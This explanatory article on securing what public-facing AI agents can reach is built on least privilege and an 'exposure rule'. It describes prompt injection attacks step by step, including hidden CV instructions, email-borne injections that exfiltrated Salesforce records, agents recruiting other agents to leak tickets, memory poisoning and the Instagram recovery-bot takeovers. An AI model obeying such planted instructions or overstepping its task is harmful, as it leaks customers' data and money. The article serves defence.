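# Securing what a public-facing AI agent can reach

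## Public-facing AI agents and how strangers can steer them

A public-facing AI agent is an AI system that acts through software tools and takes input from people its operator has not vetted. The operator is the organisation that deploys the agent and gives it access to data, accounts and services. An airline's booking assistant is a typical case. Anyone can write to it, and it can look up reservations, change seats and issue refunds. This creates a security problem because strangers supply part of the text that determines what the agent does, and the agent acts with the operator's access.

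### From chatbot to agent

An AI agent is built around a large language model, a program that takes in text and produces a continuation of it. A chatbot only shows that continuation to the user as a reply. To make an agent, developers connect the model to ordinary software that can carry out actions. The programmer and writer Simon Willison long avoided the word "agent" because everyone meant something different by it, and he once collected 211 definitions from people on Twitter. In *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, Willison (2025) settled on the definition that an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal".

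A tool is a function that the surrounding software can run at the model's request, such as a search of the order database, a refund or an outgoing email. The loop begins when the software sends the model a single text containing the operator's standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the message from the requester, the person the agent is serving in that conversation. If the model's output names a tool and fills in its inputs, the software runs the tool, adds the result to the text and sends the longer text back to the model, which may request another tool or produce an answer. The loop ends when the task is finished or the loop reaches a limit.

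Tools need permission to use business systems, usually granted through a credential such as a password, key or digital token. The agent uses the operator's credentials. When the booking assistant cancels a flight, the reservation system receives a valid request from the airline's software, but the request contains no reliable information about which customer asked for the cancellation unless the developers have made sure to include it.

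The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes an agent system as at least one generative model plus "scaffolding software" that gives the model tools to take discretionary actions. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) covers only systems that can make lasting changes outside themselves, and it excludes chatbots that are not set up to act autonomously. A support agent that can look up orders but not change anything would fall outside that scope. It can still show one customer's order to another, so securing its access matters as much as securing the access of an agent that issues refunds.

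### Who counts as the public

Support, sales, booking and account-recovery agents are plainly public-facing, since a company puts a chat box on its website for anyone to use. Account recovery is especially awkward because the people who need it cannot log in, so the agent has to deal with them before the company knows who they are.

An agent can face the public without a chat box. An assistant that sorts a company's inbox, screens job applications or processes complaint forms reads text from anyone who sends it, even if only employees give it orders. A personal assistant with access to its owner's mail is exposed in the same way, since anyone who knows the address can send it text. In late 2025 the security firm Radware found that hidden text in an incoming email could steer ChatGPT once a user had connected a mailbox and asked it to read the message. TechRadar's *This 'ZombieAgent' zero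 click vulnerability allows for silent account takeover* reports that the attack could send private data to an outside server, and that OpenAI fixed the flaw that December.

Requiring a login excludes fewer potential attackers than one might expect. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) distinguishes authentication, which verifies the identity of whoever makes a request, from authorisation, which grants that person access to certain information. It adds that the intruder may be "an otherwise legitimate user of the computer system". If a shop lets anybody open an account with an email address, a login shows only that someone with the right password has come back, not what that person intends. A paying customer may have more reason than a passer-by to seek a refund he is not owed.

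### Direct and indirect prompt injection

Prompt injection is text that makes a language model act against the instructions of its operator or user. The injection is direct if the attacker types the text to the agent. Willison (2023), in *Prompt injection*, demonstrated this with a small translation program. The developer instructed GPT-3 to translate whatever came next into French. The user then entered a request to rewrite the text in the style of an eighteenth-century pirate, and GPT-3 produced pirate English. After some experimenting, Willison got the same result from GPT-4, even though it received the developer's instructions in a separate field from the user's text. Both models are now outdated, but the example still shows the basic mechanism.

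Willison said that when a program shows its output only to the person who sent the text, a successful trick, such as getting it to write a sentence of pirate English, is rarely a serious problem. Much of what the public hears about hijacked company chatbots is of this kind, and some of it never happened. In 2026, widely shared posts claimed that users had got McDonald's support bot to debug computer code for free. Fast Company's *No, McDonald's AI bot didn't go rogue* cites a source familiar with the matter who said an internal investigation had found no evidence of this. The same article treats Amazon's shopping assistant Rufus as a real case, in which users got past its shopping instructions and drew out unrelated material, including a list of places to acquire dangerous chemicals. Rufus gave away only text, however. Tools, in Willison's words, turn prompt injection "from a curiosity to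 a genuinely dangerous vulnerability".

In indirect injection, the attacker plants instructions in something the agent will later read, such as a web page, an email, a document or a database record. The attacker never needs to talk to the agent, and the requester who sets it to work may be entirely innocent. Kai Greshake and colleagues coined the term. In Willison's mildest example, the academic Mark Riedl added a line to his own web page in white text on a white background, and Microsoft's Bing search assistant then described him as an expert on time travel. More is at stake in recruitment, where an operator might have a model score each CV against the requirements of a job. A candidate can hide a sentence in the CV that tells the model to approve it.

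Companies as well as criminals may plant such text. Alibaba Cloud, a large Chinese provider of computing services, sent AI agents prompts to obtain local data and the agents' operating instructions. It treated this as an anti-abuse measure but has said it will stop, according to The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026).

A public-facing agent that also reads outside content is open to both routes, and an attacker can combine them. Researchers at the firm Rein Security claim to have done so in March 2026 with a large retailer's shopping assistant, using only its public mobile app. According to SecurityInfoWatch's *Retailer's AI Shopping Assistant Found Vulnerable to Five-Stage Exploit Chain*, the assistant's product comparison feature could fetch pages from other websites, including pages an attacker controlled. The retailer had put a filter for off-topic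 requests on the main chat box, but the app's ordinary search field led to the same assistant with weaker filtering. Rein Security has not named the retailer, and it used the finding to argue against a rival kind of security product, so the claim warrants some caution. However, the weakness it describes, in which one input is well filtered and another is not, is fairly common.

### Why the model has no boundary between instructions and data

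A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It takes the sequence of tokens so far and computes a probability for each possible next token. The software picks one based on those probabilities, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again. The operator's instructions, the customer's message and the contents of a fetched web page are all in the same sequence, and the model uses all of them to compute the probabilities. Developers can mark where each part begins and ends, and they can train the model to give the operator's part more weight. But the marks are also tokens, and the model learns only a tendency to favor the operator's part.

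The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* for security professionals in December 2025. In it, David C, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, writes that inside a model there is no "data" and no "instruction", "only ever 'next token'". He sees filters that detect injection attempts, training that favours the operator's instructions, and labels on untrusted text as attempts to add a distinction between data and instructions to a technology that lacks it, but he grants that they make attacks harder.

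His title refers to SQL injection, an older weakness that web developers often confuse with this one. Programs use a language called SQL to query databases. Suppose a website looks up customers by surname and builds its query by pasting whatever the visitor typed into an SQL command. A visitor who types a fragment of SQL instead of a surname can extend the command, and the database will run the added part. In a bad case, the visitor can read or alter the entire database. Parameterised queries prevent this by sending the database a command with a gap for the surname and supplying the surname separately. The database fixes the command's meaning before filling the gap, so it treats whatever the visitor typed as a surname. According to David C, SQL injection peaked around 2010 and is now rare on websites, after a decade of breaches pushed developers towards better defaults.

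Both weaknesses belong to an old class of vulnerabilities. Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles*, trace it to the basic design of digital computers, which keep code and data in the same memory, so that one can be mistaken for the other. Engineers could fix the older vulnerabilities by separating code from data again, because the underlying machine handled the two differently. A prompt has no part that the model is bound to treat only as data. David C concludes that prompt injection may never have a complete remedy like the one for SQL injection. This is an expert's judgement about how current models work.

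Training a model to ignore every instruction that does not come from its operator or user would be hard to do reliably, and it would make agents much less useful. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) points out that an agent must take instructions from a tool's documentation to use the tool. It also describes an agent that is asked to summarise a bug report, finds that the bug depends on another one, and reads about both. The text on the page has changed the task in a way that helps the user. Whether such a change is welcome depends on where the text came from and how much it changes the task, and agents are currently poor at establishing where text came from. The paper also notes that a guarantee based on training is statistical. A model that refuses correctly 99 times in 100 still fails once, and an attacker can keep trying.

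### The confused deputy and least privilege

David C proposes that developers think of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy" instead of thinking of prompt injection as a kind of code injection. The phrase adapts "confused deputy", a term from the 1980s for a program tricked into using its privileges on behalf of someone who lacks them.

Hardy (1988), in *The Confused Deputy*, told what he called a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can execute, and could name a file for its debugging output. The compiler also kept statistics on its own use, so the staff had given it permission to write files in its home directory. The company's billing records were in the same directory. One customer, who had learned the name of the billing file, gave it as the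 file for his debugging output. Although he had no permission to write there himself, the operating system checked the compiler's permission and allowed the write, and the billing records were lost.

No component had malfunctioned. The compiler, in Hardy's words, "serves two masters and carries some authority from each", and it had no way to specify which authority it was using for which file. Hardy proposed that the customer hand over a capability instead of a file name. A capability is an unforgeable reference that both identifies a file and carries the right to write to it. A customer without rights to the billing file would have had no such capability to give the compiler.

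The booking assistant is in the same position as the compiler. It holds the airline's credential for its own duties, but it takes directions from a customer who has none. If the customer names somebody else's reservation and the assistant requests a cancellation, the reservation system checks the airline's credential and accepts it as valid. Hardy's programmers could work out which of the compiler's file operations served the customer and which served the company. An agent's model receives the airline's and the customer's instructions as one run of text, which is why David C thinks developers can fix the classical confused deputy but can only contain this one.

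The usual way to contain it, least privilege, is older still. It is one of eight design principles that Saltzer and Schroeder set out, and it requires every program and every user to work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". They illustrate it with the military practice of telling people only what they need to know. An airline example from the opening of their paper also shows the idea. A reservation clerk may make and cancel bookings for passengers whose names he can supply. A clerk at the boarding gate may also print the full passenger list for his flights. The airline might well withhold the list from the reservation clerk, so that a police request for it goes to the right level of management.

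An AI booking assistant built on the same pattern would have a tool that finds one reservation from a name and a booking code, but no tool that lists passengers. No message, however cunning, could then get the passenger list out of it that way. This limit is an outside control because ordinary software enforces it, and it holds whatever the model outputs. Saltzer and Schroeder claimed less for their principles than some later admirers have, writing that the principles serve best as warnings that a design needs another look.

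Governments now apply the principle to agents. In May 2026 six cyber-security agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom issued joint guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026). TechInformed reported that the agencies warned organisations not to give agents broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems, and advised starting with low-risk tasks.

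### The exposure rule

"Not broad" is a vague standard. A stricter one, the exposure rule, is that an operator must secure everything within a public-facing agent's reach as if it were exposed to the public. An agent's reach is everything it can read, change, spend or trigger, directly or through other systems. The rule is consistent with David C's view that the impact of an injection equals the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools. For the airline, the rule would mean that either the payment system itself checks who is owed a refund, so that the refund tool is safe for anyone to use, or the assistant does without the tool.

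Most companies give a human clerk access that no customer has, and rely on training, supervision and the threat of dismissal to prevent misuse. The question is whether an operator can ever safely give a public-facing agent more access than it would give a stranger, and if so, which controls it would need first.

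## What counts as within an agent's reach

To apply the exposure rule, an operator needs a list of everything its agent can reach. The agent's settings page lists its tools, but each tool can lead to other systems that the page leaves out. To find them, the operator starts with the agent's tools and credentials and adds everything these can read, change, spend or trigger. The operator then does the same for each newly added item, and repeats until a round adds nothing new. The final set, which mathematicians call a closure, is the agent's reach.

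Let R₀ be the agent's tools and credentials, and let Rₙ₊₁ be Rₙ plus everything that some member of Rₙ can read, change, spend or trigger. The agent's reach is the first Rₙ that equals Rₙ₊₁. The procedure always ends because a company has a finite number of systems, but in a badly separated network the reach may include nearly everything the company owns.

### Permission and authority

In *Paradigm Regained* (2003), Miller and Shapiro distinguished a program's permissions (what it may do to the things it can access directly) from its authority (all the effects it can cause, including through other programs). In their example, a program called Alice has permission to read a password file and a program called Bob does not. If Alice sends Bob copies of the text, Bob has authority to read the file without having permission. They add that it is unclear whether Saltzer and Schroeder's least privilege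 means least permission or least authority, and that the difference is enormous. For a public-facing agent it has to mean least authority, because a customer record that reaches an attacker has leaked no matter how many programs it passed through.

Following permissions from one system to the next gives a cautious estimate of what an agent can reach. If no path leads from the agent to the payroll system, the agent cannot affect payroll. If there is a path, the agent might affect payroll, but a program along the way may block it. Miller and Shapiro criticised earlier security research for stopping at this point, because it treated every program as hostile and so ignored programs written to enforce limits. Anyone who knows how such a program behaves can draw a tighter boundary.

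An operator can treat an action as out of the agent's reach only if something other than the model reliably prevents it. If the payment service rejects any refund larger than the price paid, whatever text it receives, then larger refunds are out of reach. The model offers no such guarantee, so the operator has to assume that it may request anything its tools accept. An instruction in the system prompt, the operator's standing text to the model, therefore does not reduce that reach. *When AI Meets the Web* (Kaya, Landerer and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments modelled on real website chatbots. Strict instructions were effective at stopping visitors from giving a bot unrelated work such as coding, but offered limited protection against visitors who tried to make it call its tools with inputs of their choosing.

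The boundary is harder to draw when people are involved. If the agent can email an employee, it can in principle trigger anything that employee can do, so a literal reading of the definition would include the whole company. It is reasonable to say the agent's reach ends at a person who checks a request against information the agent did not supply. An employee who approves whatever summary the agent writes does not limit its reach.

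### A shop's support agent

Suppose an online shop's support agent has tools to search help pages, look up orders, issue refunds and send email. All four tools use one service account, an account that belongs to software instead of a person. The account can read the whole customer table, because whoever set it up wanted the order lookup to work for every customer.

| Tool | What the shop meant to grant | What the tool and the account allow |
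|---|---|---|
| Help search | Published help pages | Every page in the help system, including drafts and staff notes |
| Order lookup | The requester's own order | Any order whose number the agent supplies; behind the tool, the whole customer table |
| Refund | Money the shop owes the requester | A refund on any order, up to whatever limit the payment service enforces |
| Email | A reply to the requester | Any text to any address, sent in the shop's name |

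The shop then has to ask what each entry in the right-hand column leads to. A refund changes an order's status, which may cause the warehouse software to cancel a delivery. An email in the shop's name can go to a supplier who trusts it, or to an internal address where other software opens a ticket for every message. If a second agent reads those tickets, its tools belong on the list as well. Lookup and email together also create an exfiltration channel, a path by which data can reach an attacker, although neither tool looks alarming alone. The agent's own reply is another such channel, which the shop cannot remove.

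If the lookup tool for the customer table accepts only an order number and returns only that order, its code is an outside control, like that of the booking tool that finds one reservation at a time. But the account behind the tool has much broader access than the tool offers. Because the tool receives an order number, much as Hardy's compiler received a file name, it has to be able to open every order, and only its code limits it to the right one.

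The code behind an agent's tools can be faulty. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' security research team, built a test investment assistant and put a SQL injection flaw in one of its tools. Through the assistant, a user could get that tool to return rows from a table of every user's transactions. Another tool fetched transactions by number without checking whose they were, so a user could see someone else's transaction by supplying its number. Unit 42 notes that this second fault is hard to detect because the request looks normal.

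The shop should write down two versions of the agent's reach, one assuming every tool works as written and one assuming a tool fails. If a tool fails, the agent is limited only by what its account can do. Giving the account fewer permissions brings the two versions closer together, even if nobody has found the flaw yet.

### Two agents that gave away more than their builders meant

Tenable's *Microsoft Copilot Studio Security Risk* (2025) describes a case very close to the shop. Tenable, a security company, used Copilot Studio, Microsoft's no-code tool for building agents, to make an AI travel agent that took bookings from customers. The bookings, with invented names and card details, were in a file on SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing system. The agent could create, fetch or edit a booking and check a price list for extras. Its instructions told it to behave restrictively, and it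 declined to answer when the researchers asked which tools it had. When they rephrased the request as new instructions, it listed every action it could perform.

Tenable had chosen an action that fetches a single record over one that fetches many, so that customers would see one booking at a time. When the researchers asked for three bookings by number, the agent ran the action three times and returned the card details for each. Tenable reports that a plain request was enough. The action limited each call to one record, but nothing limited the number of calls or tied a booking to the person asking about it.

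The agent also needed permission to edit bookings so that customers could change their dates or add guests. That permission covered every field in the record, including the price, which the builder had not meant to make editable. A prompt injection cut the price from $1,000 to $0. Tenable recommends limiting write access to particular fields, even if a company has to split up its data to do so.

A second demonstration was based on a customer-service agent that the consulting firm McKinsey had built in Copilot Studio, which Microsoft described in a video released in October 2024. The agent read emailed requests, looked up the customer's history and forwarded the case to the right consultant. Zenity, a company that sells security for AI agents, built a simplified replica, which Sharbat (2025) describes in *A Copilot Studio Story*. Anyone could start the replica by sending it an email. It had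 a file that matched customer accounts to staff, and it had tools to fetch records from Salesforce (a widely used system for customer data) and to send email.

Zenity's researchers emailed the inbox as an outsider would. Their first emails got the agent to send back the names of its data sources and tools. According to Zenity's *AgentFlayer*, a later email made it return the entire staff file, and another made it fetch customer records from Salesforce and email them to the attacker. No employee had to click or approve anything. Microsoft classed the flaw as critical, issued a fix about two months after the report and paid Zenity $8,000. Zenity's own tests suggest that the fix was mainly a filter that recognises injection attempts. If so, it blocked those particular messages without reducing what such an agent can reach.

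Zenity's demonstration obtained dozens of Salesforce records, as many as fitted in one email, although Zenity claimed to have taken the company's "entire" customer database. The staff file had about ten rows. Mitchell (2025), in *A Customer Service AI Agent Spits Out Complete Salesforce Records*, reports that the replica used a Salesforce test environment, and nobody attacked McKinsey's actual agent. Still, the mechanism does not depend on the number of rows. The agent needed customer records to route a request and email to forward it, and the model chose the recipient. If the email tool had accepted only staff addresses, the records could not have left by that route.

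### Less obvious routes

In both demonstrations, the tools were at least visible in the agent's settings. Other parts of an agent's reach are easier to overlook, and the most common is probably its maker's own account. Copilot Studio lets makers connect agents to company systems with their own logins. Microsoft's security researchers warned in February 2026 that every user of such an agent inherits the maker's permissions. Certain tools use the maker's login by default, and makers also choose this option for convenience while testing, and then publish the agent with the same access. If a manager at the shop built the support agent this way, it could reach whatever the manager can open, possibly including the payroll.

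The same researchers list passwords and keys that makers paste into an agent's logic, connections that nobody uses any more, and agents whose owners have left the company. An unused agent still responds to calls if it remains published. In one of their examples, a member of the support team connects a help-desk agent to internal customer tables and doesn't require a login, assuming that only colleagues will use it. Microsoft counts more than half of the ten faults on its list in that one agent.

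A general-purpose tool can give an agent access to more than its label suggests. Unit 42's assistant had a tool for reading news pages that could also open pages on the company's private network, which outsiders could not visit directly. Another tool ran short programs to draw charts. The researchers used it to read credential files of the kind someone might leave in a shared folder, and to obtain the access token for the cloud service account the machine ran under. That token is a credential, so it starts a new round of the procedure, and everything it opens counts as within the agent's reach.

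Users can read the system prompt too. Users of Unit 42's assistant could write only to a front agent, which passed work to two others. The researchers obtained the instructions and tool descriptions of all three by asking the front agent to forward their questions. A discount code or internal telephone number in a system prompt is therefore within a stranger's reach, even if the prompt says to keep it confidential.

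Some agents keep notes from one conversation to use in later ones. If the agent can write to this memory, a stranger may be able to plant text there that affects the next customer. *Pwn the Enterprise* (2025), a summary of a conference talk by Zenity's researchers, describes a version of this attack on a single user, in which planted memories gave an attacker control of the victim's ChatGPT in later conversations as well. In one case, ChatGPT recommended a malicious software library when the victim asked for help with code. OpenAI has since blocked the injection the researchers used. The problem would be worse for a shop whose agent keeps one memory for all its customers, because the attacker would need no connection to the victim.

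The last of these routes is through staff screens. When the support agent hands a difficult case to an employee, its summary appears in the employee's ticket program. The employee may act on a false summary. If the program treats the summary as HTML instead of plain text, a script hidden in it can run in the employee's browser, with the employee's login. So the shop has to include the ticket program in its list of what the agent can reach, even though the agent has no tool that opens it.

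### Agents that recruit other agents

ServiceNow sells software that large companies use to handle support tickets and other internal work. Agents in its AI product, Now Assist, can find one another and share a task that one of them cannot finish alone. In 2025 AppOmni, which checks the configuration of such business software, tested how this affects what an agent can reach. Three default settings make the sharing possible: the available models support it, the software puts agents published in the same channel on one team, and it marks each published agent as one that others may find. AppOmni's Aaron Costello, who ran the test, writes that users often do not realise their agents have been grouped.

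Costello used two agents supplied by ServiceNow, one that read support tickets and sorted them into categories, and another that could read, create and change records. Only an administrator could use either agent. He created an ordinary user who could open tickets but could not read anyone else's, and as that user he filed a ticket with instructions hidden in its description. When the administrator set the sorting agent to work on the ticket, it brought in the record-changing agent, and together they copied the text of a confidential ticket into the ordinary user's ticket, where that user could read it. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout.

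The agents ran with the rights of the administrator who started the task, and the person who wrote the ticket had none of those rights. In other tests, Costello got agents to give a user the administrator role and, where outgoing mail was available, to email data out. The sorting agent's reach included the tools of every agent on its team. A review of only its own tools would have suggested that the worst outcome was a ticket in the wrong category. Its reach also included the ticket system as an exfiltration channel, since any field that an agent can write to and an attacker can read will serve as one.

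ServiceNow told Costello that the behaviour was intended. AdExchanger's *How Agentic AI Can Break In The Real World* reports that the company updated its documentation, emailed customers about the risk and left the feature on by default. It did patch a separate flaw that AppOmni had found, which let an attacker impersonate an account holder by knowing an email address. ServiceNow's position has some merit, because companies buy the product so that specialised agents can work together, and the agents used no access that the administrator lacked. But it leaves customers to work out what the agents can reach, and they may not know that the agents can call each other.

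Costello told AdExchanger that putting a human in the loop was the only fix, and he conceded that this would defeat much of the purpose of automation. In his own article, he suggests a partial remedy that gives up less automation by putting agents on separate teams so that a harmless one cannot call a powerful one. An attack could still succeed, but the attacker would have fewer tools to use.

### Are these configurations typical?

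All three demonstrations come from companies that sell protection against the problem they demonstrate, and in each case the researchers set up the target themselves. In *How Simple Prompt Injection Exposes Enterprise AI Agents*, Johnson (2026) objects to Tenable's test, writing that companies usually keep customer-facing agents away from internal document systems and that most would not deploy one that could open their SharePoint files. He works for CData, which sells a rival approach, but his objection is fair. Zenity itself describes the agent in its conference demonstration as "misconfigured".

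The objection is weaker against AppOmni's test, because the default settings let the agents find each other. But the attack also needed tools that could act without a person's approval, and AppOmni advises customers not to allow that for sensitive actions.

Counts of agents on the open internet give some idea of how common the ingredients are. *Pwn the Enterprise* reports that Zenity found more than 3,500 Copilot Studio agents online. Mitchell reports Zenity's warning that these agents "remain wide open" to similar attacks, but the count alone doesn't establish this, because finding an agent doesn't show what data it can reach. Zenity's *Agentic Recon* later put the number of existing Copilot Studio agents in the tens of thousands, though some may require a login. *Total Recon*, a talk by two Zenity researchers (Efrat and Ben Chaim, 2026), covered several platforms and reported thousands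 of agents that required no login. Zenity grants that a publicly reachable agent is not necessarily a vulnerability, and many presumably give out only public information, such as opening hours. But at least one gave the researchers a confidential document from a Fortune 500 company.

Microsoft also changed Copilot Studio during the period these figures cover. Agents used to be open to the public unless the maker chose otherwise, but a company login is now the default. Newer agents may well be better protected than the ones Zenity first counted. But Microsoft's researchers wrote in 2026 that they repeatedly see agents without logins and with excessive privileges in real companies. They give no numbers, though Microsoft has little reason to exaggerate faults in how customers use its product.

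The best count from outside the security industry comes from Kaya and colleagues at the University of California, Santa Barbara, who studied 17 add-ons that put a chatbot on a website. They found the add-ons on 10,417 sites in a web archive from August 2024, and on 17,474 by April 2025. Some of the chatbots no longer worked; in a check of 200 sites, 125 had one that answered. About 13% of the online shops they sampled had already let their chatbot read material written by outsiders, such as customer reviews. Eight of the add-ons, used by about 8,000 of the sites, let visitors forge earlier parts of the conversation, including messages that appeared to come from the operator. Many of the chatbots had tools, including web search and order lookup.

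Careless set-ups are therefore common among small operators. The study deliberately left out the platforms that larger companies buy, such as Zendesk and Intercom, which Kaya and colleagues consider generally less prone to these faults, so it cannot show how a bank's support agent is set up. It also did not measure how much the accounts behind the tools could read.

Ordinary software often has more access than it needs. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites one vendor's analysis of cloud systems, in which accounts used only 1% of the permissions they held. It also cites a finding that 99.8% of 447,000 automated workflows on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, had more access than they needed. Neither figure is about AI agents, but the people who set up agents work in the same companies under the same deadlines, so they are probably not much more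 careful with a newer technology.

Many agents, then, are open to strangers, and accounts with far too much access are normal. None of these counts measures how many agents combine the two, which is what the objection is about. Tenable's arrangement, with card numbers in a file that a customer chatbot can open, may well be rare, but Johnson thinks the underlying mistake is common. He describes an assistant for sales staff that connects to Salesforce through one broad account and is instructed to show each person only their own territory. The shop's support agent has the same design, except that its users are strangers.

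## The harms that reachable resources must be protected against

Once the shop has listed everything its support agent can reach, it has to decide how to protect each item. The right protection depends on what harm could come to the item and who would cause it, because a control that works well against one kind of harm or culprit may do nothing against another.

### What can happen to a resource

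Saltzer and Schroeder, whose 1975 paper set out least privilege, sorted security violations into three kinds: reading information without permission, changing it without permission, and preventing others from using it. With an agent, the third often means using up a resource. The shop pays for the computation behind every reply, so a script that sends thousands of long messages runs up a bill even if the agent refuses every request.

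An agent also lets a stranger use the operator's resources to attack someone else. A fraudulent email from the shop's address is more convincing than one from an unknown sender. The shop may lose no data or money, and its records may look normal afterwards.

| Resource | Read | Changed | Used up | Used against someone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer table | A stranger learns where a customer lives | A parcel goes to a new address | Constant lookups slow the database for staff | Real order details make a fraudulent phone call convincing |
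| Refund tool | Past refunds show what a customer bought | The records show a refund that nobody was owed | The shop pays out money | A fraudster turns purchases on a stolen card into cash |
| Email | Old messages leak, if the account can open the mailbox | Messages disappear, if the account can delete them | The shop reaches its daily sending limit | Customers and suppliers receive fraud in the shop's name |

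The same item can need strict protection against one harm and none against another. Anyone may read the shop's published refund policy, but if a stranger could edit it, they could mislead every customer who looked it up, as well as the agent, which answers questions from that page.

### Who causes the harm

Harm can come from a stranger in the chat, a stranger who plants content for the agent to read, someone who steals the agent's credentials, or the agent itself, which may disclose something it shouldn't or overstep its task with no attacker involved. The shop could defend well against any one of these and still be vulnerable to the others.

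Suppose a company puts a filter on its agent's chat box to block suspicious messages, and someone hides instructions in a product review. When a customer asks whether the product is any good, the filter correctly lets the harmless question through. The agent then reads the reviews to answer it, and the hidden instructions enter the prompt without passing through the filter.

Even if the shop bars the agent from reading anything outsiders have written, a stranger in the chat can still type in someone else's order number. The lookup tool will return the order without any hidden instruction or trick in the message.

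Credential theft calls for different measures. The shop might restrict access to the agent's credential and have the order database accept it only from the agent's server, so that a stolen copy is useless elsewhere. These measures don't stop a stranger from talking the agent into making a request, because that request comes from the right server with the right credential.

How well a control protects the shop depends partly on where it is enforced. To catch the agent's own mistakes, the shop might require an employee to approve every refund above $100. If the agent's software enforces this rule, a thief with the credential can avoid it by sending refund requests straight to the payment service. If the payment service enforces it, the rule applies no matter who sends the request, because every refund has to go through that service.

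### The takeovers of Instagram accounts

In the spring of 2026, strangers took over thousands of Instagram accounts by asking Instagram's support agent for help. Meta had announced the assistant the previous December, promising to make account recovery "faster and simpler", according to Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers* (2026). In March, Meta (2026) began rolling it out worldwide on Facebook and Instagram to give round-the-clock help with account problems. Meta's product page, *Customer support*, lists actions the assistant can take directly, including resetting passwords, setting up two-factor authentication and helping people regain access to their accounts. The assistant could therefore change who controlled an account, and it did this for people who had not logged in.

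The attackers made their connection appear to come from the account owner's area, which kept Instagram's automatic protections from reacting. They then asked the assistant to link a new email address to the account. According to Krebs on Security (2026), the assistant sent a one-time code to the new address, and the code allowed a password reset. The Next Web's *Hackers hijacked Instagram accounts by asking Meta's own AI chatbot* reports that TechCrunch confirmed that the mailbox shown in one of the attackers' videos had received such a code. Because this security check used the new address, it proved only that the attacker could read mail sent there.

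Meta explained the fault in its *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general. The system should have compared the address the requester supplied with the one on the account, and rejected the request if they differed. Because of a bug in "a separate code path", it did not compare them properly and sent the reset link to the stranger's address. Press accounts describe a code rather than a link, but the missing check is the same. Meta maintains that the support tool itself worked as intended.

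A second check may also have failed. The Decoder relays a claim by a security blog, The CyberSec Guru, that some attackers passed an automated identity check with fake selfie videos generated from the victims' public photos. Meta does not mention this in its letter, and the blog is the only source for the claim.

The breach lasted more than six weeks. The Office of the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) date the breach to 17 April and Meta's discovery of it to 31 May. Krebs on Security reports that word of the method began to spread across several Telegram channels that same day, though Engadget cites a report that Telegram users had been discussing the weakness since March. Meta's own monitoring had apparently missed weeks of password resets going to unfamiliar addresses.

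### Whose accounts, and how many

404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access*, the first press report, linked the method to takeovers of accounts belonging to the Obama White House, the cosmetics retailer Sephora and the Chief Master Sergeant of the US Space Force. The White House account, dormant since 2017, began posting political messages. Meta confirmed the hack but disputed that it involved this method, according to The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta’s AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts*. Less famous victims often had short usernames, which collectors buy. The hackers claimed to have taken names worth more than half a million dollars in total.

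Meta's official figure, filed in Maine, is 20,225 people. It covers accounts without two-factor authentication where somebody reset the password through the tool and an unauthorised person probably logged in. Meta calls the count an upper bound because the owners may have made some of the resets themselves. The *New York Times* later saw internal documents with a larger total. *In AI blunder, more than 34,000 Instagram accounts were attacked* (Isaac and Tan, 2026) reports that the hack affected roughly 34,000 accounts, and that attackers breached 20,000 of them and changed the usernames of more than 3,500. The number of breaches is close to Meta's count. The other 14,000 or so were probably accounts where an attacker obtained a reset but could not log in.

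Intruders could read private messages, birth dates and contact details, though Meta could not determine what they had looked at. They changed passwords and usernames, and used some of the accounts to show propaganda to the owners' followers. In its *Notice of security incident* (2026), Meta told users that an intruder might also have entered any Facebook or Threads account they had connected to Instagram. By the definition used for the shop, those connected accounts were also within the support assistant's reach.

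### Did two-factor authentication stop the attack?

Two-factor authentication requires a second proof besides the password to log in, such as a code sent to a phone. Sources conflict on whether it protected people in this case. Quartz (2026) reported early on that the flaw let attackers bypass it. Android Authority's *Instagram accounts continue to be hacked* reported the same and gave the example of Jane Manchun Wong, who is known for examining the code of popular apps. She said she had lost a secondary account even though it had two-factor authentication.

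Meta said in its letter that an attacker could log in after the reset only if the owner had not turned on two-factor authentication. Krebs on Security found that the hackers had said their method failed against accounts protected this way. Engadget corrected its article on 10 June to say that attackers had triggered password resets on such accounts but had not gotten into them.

The evidence that the second factor worked is stronger. The hackers were advertising their method, so they had no reason to invent a limit to it. Password resets on protected accounts would also explain some of the early reports, since an owner whose password has changed may well think the account is lost. That doesn't explain what happened to Wong's secondary account if she really lost it, but an attacker may have gotten into that one another way. Meta's count can't settle whether the second factor worked, because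 it excludes every account that had one.

If the second factor did work, it was because the login system required it separately, after the assistant had finished. It would have given no protection if the assistant could also have switched it off.

### What Meta changed

Meta says that on the day it discovered the attacks, it disabled the support tool, removed the faulty code path and cancelled all unused reset links sent through it. It also required a security check for the affected accounts. It promised to repair the email comparison before relaunching the tool and to review similar recovery systems across its services. By 12 June it was telling users it had fixed the bug.

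Meta's spokesman Andy Stone said on Monday 1 June that the company had resolved the issue, but The Next Web, citing TechCrunch, reported more lost accounts on Tuesday. Members of a Telegram channel claimed that Meta had only removed the button that opened the support chat, and that scripts could still reach the service behind it. Nobody seems to have verified this claim, and it contradicts Meta's letter. It would be an easy mistake to make, though, because removing the button would make the chat look closed even if attackers could still reach the service directly.

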